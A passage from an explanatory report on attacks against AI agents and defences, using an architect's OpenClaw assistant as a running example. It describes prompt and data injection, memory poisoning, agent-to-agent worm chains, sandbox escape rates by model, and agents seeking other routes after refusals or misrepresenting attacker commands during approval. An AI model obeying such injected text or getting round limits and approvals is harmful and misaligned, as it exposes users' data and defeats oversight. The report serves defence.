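| Stealing credentials | Malicious skills; probably the theft of Cline's publishing token | The false-gateway chain |
| Gaining wider permissions | Reportedly, the membership token that unlocked Bankrbot's transfers | Rewriting the list of approved programs |
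| Poisoning memory | Attempts to plant recommendations | Walsh's mailbox test and the controlled studies |
| Passing instructions to another agent | Grok's post to Bankrbot, a single hop | Chains of up to five hops in *AgentWorm* |
| Self-copying text | Attempts on Moltbook, with little success | *AgentWorm* and *Mind Viruses* |

The Cline incident resembled a worm in that an attack that probably began with one agent ended by installing another. Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, says it affected about 4,000 machines and calls it a hint of a worm rather than an actual one.

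### Tracing an action to its source

By the end of Walsh's attack, a script on the user's computer was forwarding mail from the user's account. The user's agent had edited the script, and the agent's notes listed the attacker's address as the user's. An investigator who started with the mail log might suspect the user, a faulty script or the model before considering emails the user had deleted weeks earlier.

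An attacker's role therefore describes where an attack began, but not who appears responsible at the end. If the same thing happened to Ruth, a stranger would have started the attack by writing an email, but the final action would carry her name.

To trace it back, an investigator would need four linked records:

- **Incoming text:** the account, channel and message it came from, and how the system verified the sender.
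- **Memory entries:** the sources behind each entry, and the run that wrote it.
- **Changes to instructions and scripts:** the old and new versions, and the run that made the change.
- **Tool calls:** all the text in the context window at the time, and any approval a person gave.

With these, Ruth could trace the forwarded mail to the changed script, and the script to the hourly run that changed it. That run's records would contain the attacker's last email and the false memory, which would lead her to the earlier emails. She would know everything the model had read, but she couldn't be certain which sentence caused the action.

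OpenClaw's record of where messages between sessions come from covers only part of this. It labels a message as coming from an outside user, another session or the system itself, and can also include the session, channel and tool. If the mail-sorting run passed a stranger's request to Ruth's main session, the label would correctly show that the request came from another session but not, by itself, that a stranger wrote it.

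Suwansathit and colleagues propose requiring an origin tag on every piece of text that enters the context window. Ordinary code would check the tag before allowing a tool call. The tag would have to survive summarising, the step at which Walsh's warnings disappeared. A cautious rule would give each summary the trust level of its least trusted source. But most of what an email agent remembers comes from other people's emails, so the rule would mark much of its memory as untrusted. Walsh recommends marking such summaries but accepts that keeping all untrusted material out of memory may not be feasible.

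Even complete records can trace an attack only to the accounts used, which may not reveal who was using them. Walsh sent the emails from many different addresses, so complete records would have led the user only to those mailboxes.

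## Defences that limit damage whoever the attacker is

Ruth may never find out who was behind a hostile email, and she may not notice it until the damage is done. Allowlists, device keys and registry scans each guard a single entry point, and training the model to resist injections sometimes fails. The agent therefore also needs limits that hold after the model has obeyed the wrong person. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around defences inside the model, which would make such limits even more important.

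### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets a simple limit on what an agent should combine. Within one session, it should have no more than two of these three properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

A stranger can get Ruth's drawings only if the email reaches the model and the agent can both open the drawings and send them out, so blocking any one of these steps stops the attack. If a task needs all three, Meta recommends human approval or another reliable check.

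Ruth's agent has all three whenever it sorts the mail. She could remove any one of them, at a price.

| What Ruth removes | How the agent would work | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads only messages from people she trusts | Enquiries from new clients, contractors' posts and most webpages |
| Private data | It sorts mail without access to project files or older correspondence | Answers that draw on the practice's own records |
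| Outside actions | It drafts replies but can't send them, run commands or open any web address it likes | Automatic replies, and skills that run scripts |

The third option would hardly interfere with Ruth's request to summarise Slack messages and make a to-do list. The agent has to read other people's posts and private conversations, but it only has to reply to her. She would have to change a setting, though, because OpenClaw by default lets an agent with the message tool send messages to other conversations and messaging services.

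The rule applies within a session, but a stranger's false claim can carry over to later sessions in OpenClaw's memory files. To follow the rule properly, Ruth would have to count those files as untrusted input too.

Meta doesn't present the rule as a complete defence. The rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers, and a user may approve a dangerous action without reading it.

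### Deciding permission outside the model

In an agent with external authorisation, a tool call is only a request. Ordinary code checks the tool's name and settings, the user and the task against a set of rules, then allows the call, refuses it or asks a person to decide.

Whether an action is authorised depends on the agent's task as well as the tool it uses. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays approved invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. A rule that checks only the supplier and the amount could let the agent pay for the renewal, even though nobody has authorised it to renew a contract.

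Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off over where to put the check. A check in code close to the model can use more information about the task but is easier to bypass. A check at the service is harder to bypass, but the only information available there may be the agent's valid login, even when a contractor's hidden sentence prompted the request. They recommend checks in several places.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a design with a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor between the agent and the operating system. The gate receives each action in a fixed format, so it doesn't have to interpret a command line. Each approval works once and covers only the exact bytes that will run, so nobody can change the command after approval. On a benchmark of 313 cases, the attack success rate fell from 98.3% with direct execution to 7.7%, and the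 gate wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. A rerun of 66 attacks on the real implementation gave a similar overall rate, but results for individual cases often differed.

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) check each tool before an agent can use it and again at each call. They tested the first check on eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions of real ones. Based on each tool's description, system calls and behaviour in a test run, their rules rejected six of the malicious tools and admitted all eight harmless ones, but with restrictions. When they added source code analysis, the rules caught a seventh malicious tool but also rejected two harmless ones, because legitimate administrative tools have many of the same powers as malware.

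The second check gave the right answer in all 20 test scenarios, but this is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere, since Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios and the rules together. In a more informative test, they removed the rules about combinations of actions from one version of the system, which then allowed four dangerous workflows it had previously blocked. In one of their examples, an agent reads a database and then updates a project on GitHub, which can publish private records even though each step is acceptable on its own.

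### Permissions that shrink as agents delegate

When an agent passes part of a task to a sub-agent, the limits on the task can get lost. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the payment service accepts the sub-agent's valid credential.

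Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that a sub-agent should have only the permissions that everyone above it in the chain also has:

effective permissions = user's ∩ main agent's ∩ sub-agent's

Suppose Ruth can read mail, send mail and open project files. To get a summary, she lets the main agent read mail and open files. The main agent calls a sub-agent whose software can read and send mail. The sub-agent gets only the permissions that Ruth, the main agent and its own software all have. Here that is reading mail, so it can't send anything, even if an attacker takes complete control of it through a hostile email. Permissions also expire, so an attacker can't use them after the task has ended.

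The calculation is easy, but users often don't specify the permissions it needs. A user who says "Deal with these invoices" gives only a goal, and software that turns it into a list of permissions may grant too many. Narrow permissions also don't control what an agent can infer by combining sources. For example, a calendar, a mailbox and a contact list might together reveal that a client is about to sell a building, even if none of them does alone. Tallam's prototype applied the rule correctly in every trial and took only microseconds per decision, but Tallam has not yet tested the complete design with a working agent.

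### Tracking where data came from

Suppose Ruth asks her agent to find the client's address in the latest emails and send the project timetable there. In a plan-first design, one model receives only her request and writes the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and extracts the address. A hostile email can't add a step to the plan because the planning model never reads it.

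*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that this separation protects the choice and order of actions, but not the values the agent uses or the conditions that determine which branch of the plan it follows. For example, the email can still supply a false address.

Data-origin tracking covers this gap. It labels each value with its origin and applies the same label to anything derived from that value, like the origin tags that Suwansathit and colleagues propose. Ordinary code can then check the labels before a tool call. That code could refuse to send the timetable to an address that came only from an outside email, or to put private data into a public web request.

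*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on 96 ordinary tasks and 108 attacks, using GPT-5.2. The attacks disguised an attacker's data as trusted data, for example by making a message appear to come from somebody else. They didn't give the model new instructions.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
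|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.5% | 49.1% |
| Unpredictable names for data fields | 83.3% | 28.7% |
| Rules for each tool call | 81.4% | 22.2% |
| Strict data-origin tracking | 36.5% | 0% |

Rules for each tool call more than halved the attacks' success rate, but the agent completed about five fewer tasks in every hundred. Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed 50 fewer tasks in every hundred. A plan-first design without tracking still let 40.7% of the attacks through, and a classifier that looks for injected instructions detected none of the 108 attacks. On the same model with no added defence, only 0.2% of 935 conventional injection attacks succeeded, so an agent that resists injected instructions can still be seriously vulnerable to false data.

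*SPA* (2026) reports a similar drop in task completion. Its plan-first agent completed 53.0% of tasks without tracking and 29.0% with it. Tracking reduced successful attacks from four to none in 949 runs, a small gain because the plan had already stopped nearly all the attacks in that benchmark. But a fixed plan doesn't stop attacks like Choi and colleagues'.

These systems may complete fewer tasks partly because of how developers have built them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an agent that tracks data throughout. On a set of banking tasks, it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, a leading plan-first design, with CaMeL's policy checks turned off. Turning those checks on halves the number CaMeL completes.

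Tracking can also fail because of an ordinary bug. Choi and colleagues found that CaMeL's normal mode lost some labels when the second model extracted a value, and 23.1% of attacks succeeded.

Even perfect labels don't protect an agent's judgement. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that an agent has to read untrusted material to review a paper or rank products, and the material can bias its decision without containing a command. If Ruth asks an agent to pick the best of five suppliers' quotes, a misleading quote could win without the agent taking any forbidden action.

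### Sandboxes and the 17% figure

A program running in a sandbox can reach only certain files, network addresses and other programs. Ruth could run the invoice skill's script in a container that has only the invoices folder and no internet connection. If the script contained malware, the malware couldn't read her other projects or send anything to its developer.

A sandbox would not stop the agent from misusing a tool outside the container. As Surapani and colleagues explain, it can block a command that deletes files, but it can't judge whether an email suits the user's task. It also has no effect on a program that Ruth installs herself, such as the fake Yahoo Finance skill.

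Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, tested OpenClaw with 47 adversarial scenarios and six models. The study's 17% defence rate is the average for one category, sandbox escape, and not OpenClaw's overall score. That category had only three scenarios, so with six models the rate amounts to about three blocked attempts in 18.

The "sandbox" in these tests was a folder the agent was supposed to stay in. During the baseline tests, the software recorded commands that reached outside the folder but did not block them. The figure therefore measures how often models stayed inside the folder, not how well a container would have confined them. Shan and colleagues recommend containers or virtual machines.

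The overall rates varied widely between models. The researchers also added a layer that checked tool calls against lists of safe and risky patterns. It blocked the most dangerous calls and held others for approval.

| Model in OpenClaw | Attacks stopped without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% |
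| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

The weakest model's overall score is also 17%. The range of 19% to 92% comes from the last column. Shan and colleagues call the layer "human-in-the-loop" but leave testing with human operators to future work, so the results show which calls the software intercepted, not which ones people would have approved. The scenarios also don't measure how much harmless work the layer would interrupt.

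### What people approve

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers approved or refused an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent's final request, to send a report to an approved auditor, looks harmless, but the agent has already copied the full invoice data into the attachment.

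Each volunteer made 12 decisions with one of four interfaces.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

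Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two interfaces could be due to chance. Even with the best one, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a study where every second request was unsafe. Someone who sees one unsafe request a month would probably pay less attention.

Permission rules that users set in advance don't necessarily improve protection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. One group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who decided on each action individually. They had mostly put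 off the decision by choosing "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. Participants in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

Some users stop reading requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the effect of a command clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness instead of trust, so software that learns from them could mistake one for the other. It also notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, so refusing once may not prevent the action. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

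An attentive person can still be misled if the explanation comes from a deceived model. In Choi and colleagues' attacks on coding agents, the agent asked before running the attacker's command but presented it as a fix from the project's maintainer. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by taking the evidence from a separate record of the agent's actions. Their monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could block actions itself, the share of unsafe actions that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, a better result than any group of volunteers achieved.

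Approval also has to come early enough. OpenAI points out that an agent that has already read sensitive records might reveal them by another permitted route, even if it is stopped from sending a message.

### How much usefulness these limits cost

People may object that these defences make an assistant less useful, because they want one that can read anything and act on what it reads. Ruth would like her agent to read a new client's enquiry, check her calendar and reply with a meeting time, which requires all three properties in Meta's rule. An agent that completes only 36.5% of its tasks is of little use as an assistant.

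One reply is to apply strict limits only where a mistake could do serious harm. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, lets its agents read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. They need approval to submit a computing job or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, partly because writing there could change the agent's permissions. If Ruth's agent sent 20 emails a day and she spent 33 seconds checking each, approval would take 11 minutes. If the agent asked only about the three that went to new addresses, approval would take less than two minutes.

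Developers can also split a job into stages. Meta suggests that an agent could search the web first, without private data, and then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens internal systems. Ruth's agent could use both web research and her private files in one session, but it couldn't send anything out after it disconnected.

Better designs may further reduce the performance lost to these defences. *ATrust* (2026) adjusts what the agent may trust during a task, because a fixed boundary can discard information the task needs. With GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, it cut the attack success rate from 50.19% to 3.61% and reduced performance on ordinary tasks by only 1.67%. That is a much better trade-off than strict tracking achieved in Choi and colleagues' tests, but the models and attacks were different. Attackers who adapted to earlier defences also succeeded far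 more often than those in the original tests.

These defences work well for tasks that Ruth can describe in advance. They work less well when the untrusted text contains the task itself, such as a client's email listing five changes to a drawing. A plan written before anyone reads the email can't include those changes. Ruth has to trust the client's emails to direct the agent, approve the changes herself, or do the work without the agent. Meta accepts that some useful agents, such as those running in the background, don't fit its rule easily.

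### Which attackers each defence affects

The table's judgements apply when Ruth has set up each defence properly. They are based on how the defences work, since nobody has tested all of them against every attacker. An insider who can edit the gateway's configuration could turn off any defence that depends on it.

| Defence | Attackers it limits most | Attackers it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of Two | Content authors and public-channel participants, whose text can't lead to both private data and an outside action | Device impersonators with operator rights, who can change the settings |
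| Authorisation outside the model | Other users of a shared agent, if the rules give each person different permissions | Message senders using Ruth's stolen account, who have her permissions |
| Shrinking permissions | Content authors whose text reaches a sub-agent | Skill developers whose scripts run with the full rights of Ruth's computer account |
| Data-origin tracking | Content authors and public-channel participants, whose text carries an untrusted label | A stolen account or a false phone, whose messages carry a trusted label |
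| Sandboxing | Skill developers who hide malware in a script | Skill developers who persuade Ruth to run it herself, and message senders who misuse permitted tools |
| Human approval | Content authors and skill developers whose attack needs an obviously unusual action | Device impersonators who can approve requests themselves, and anyone whose request looks routine |
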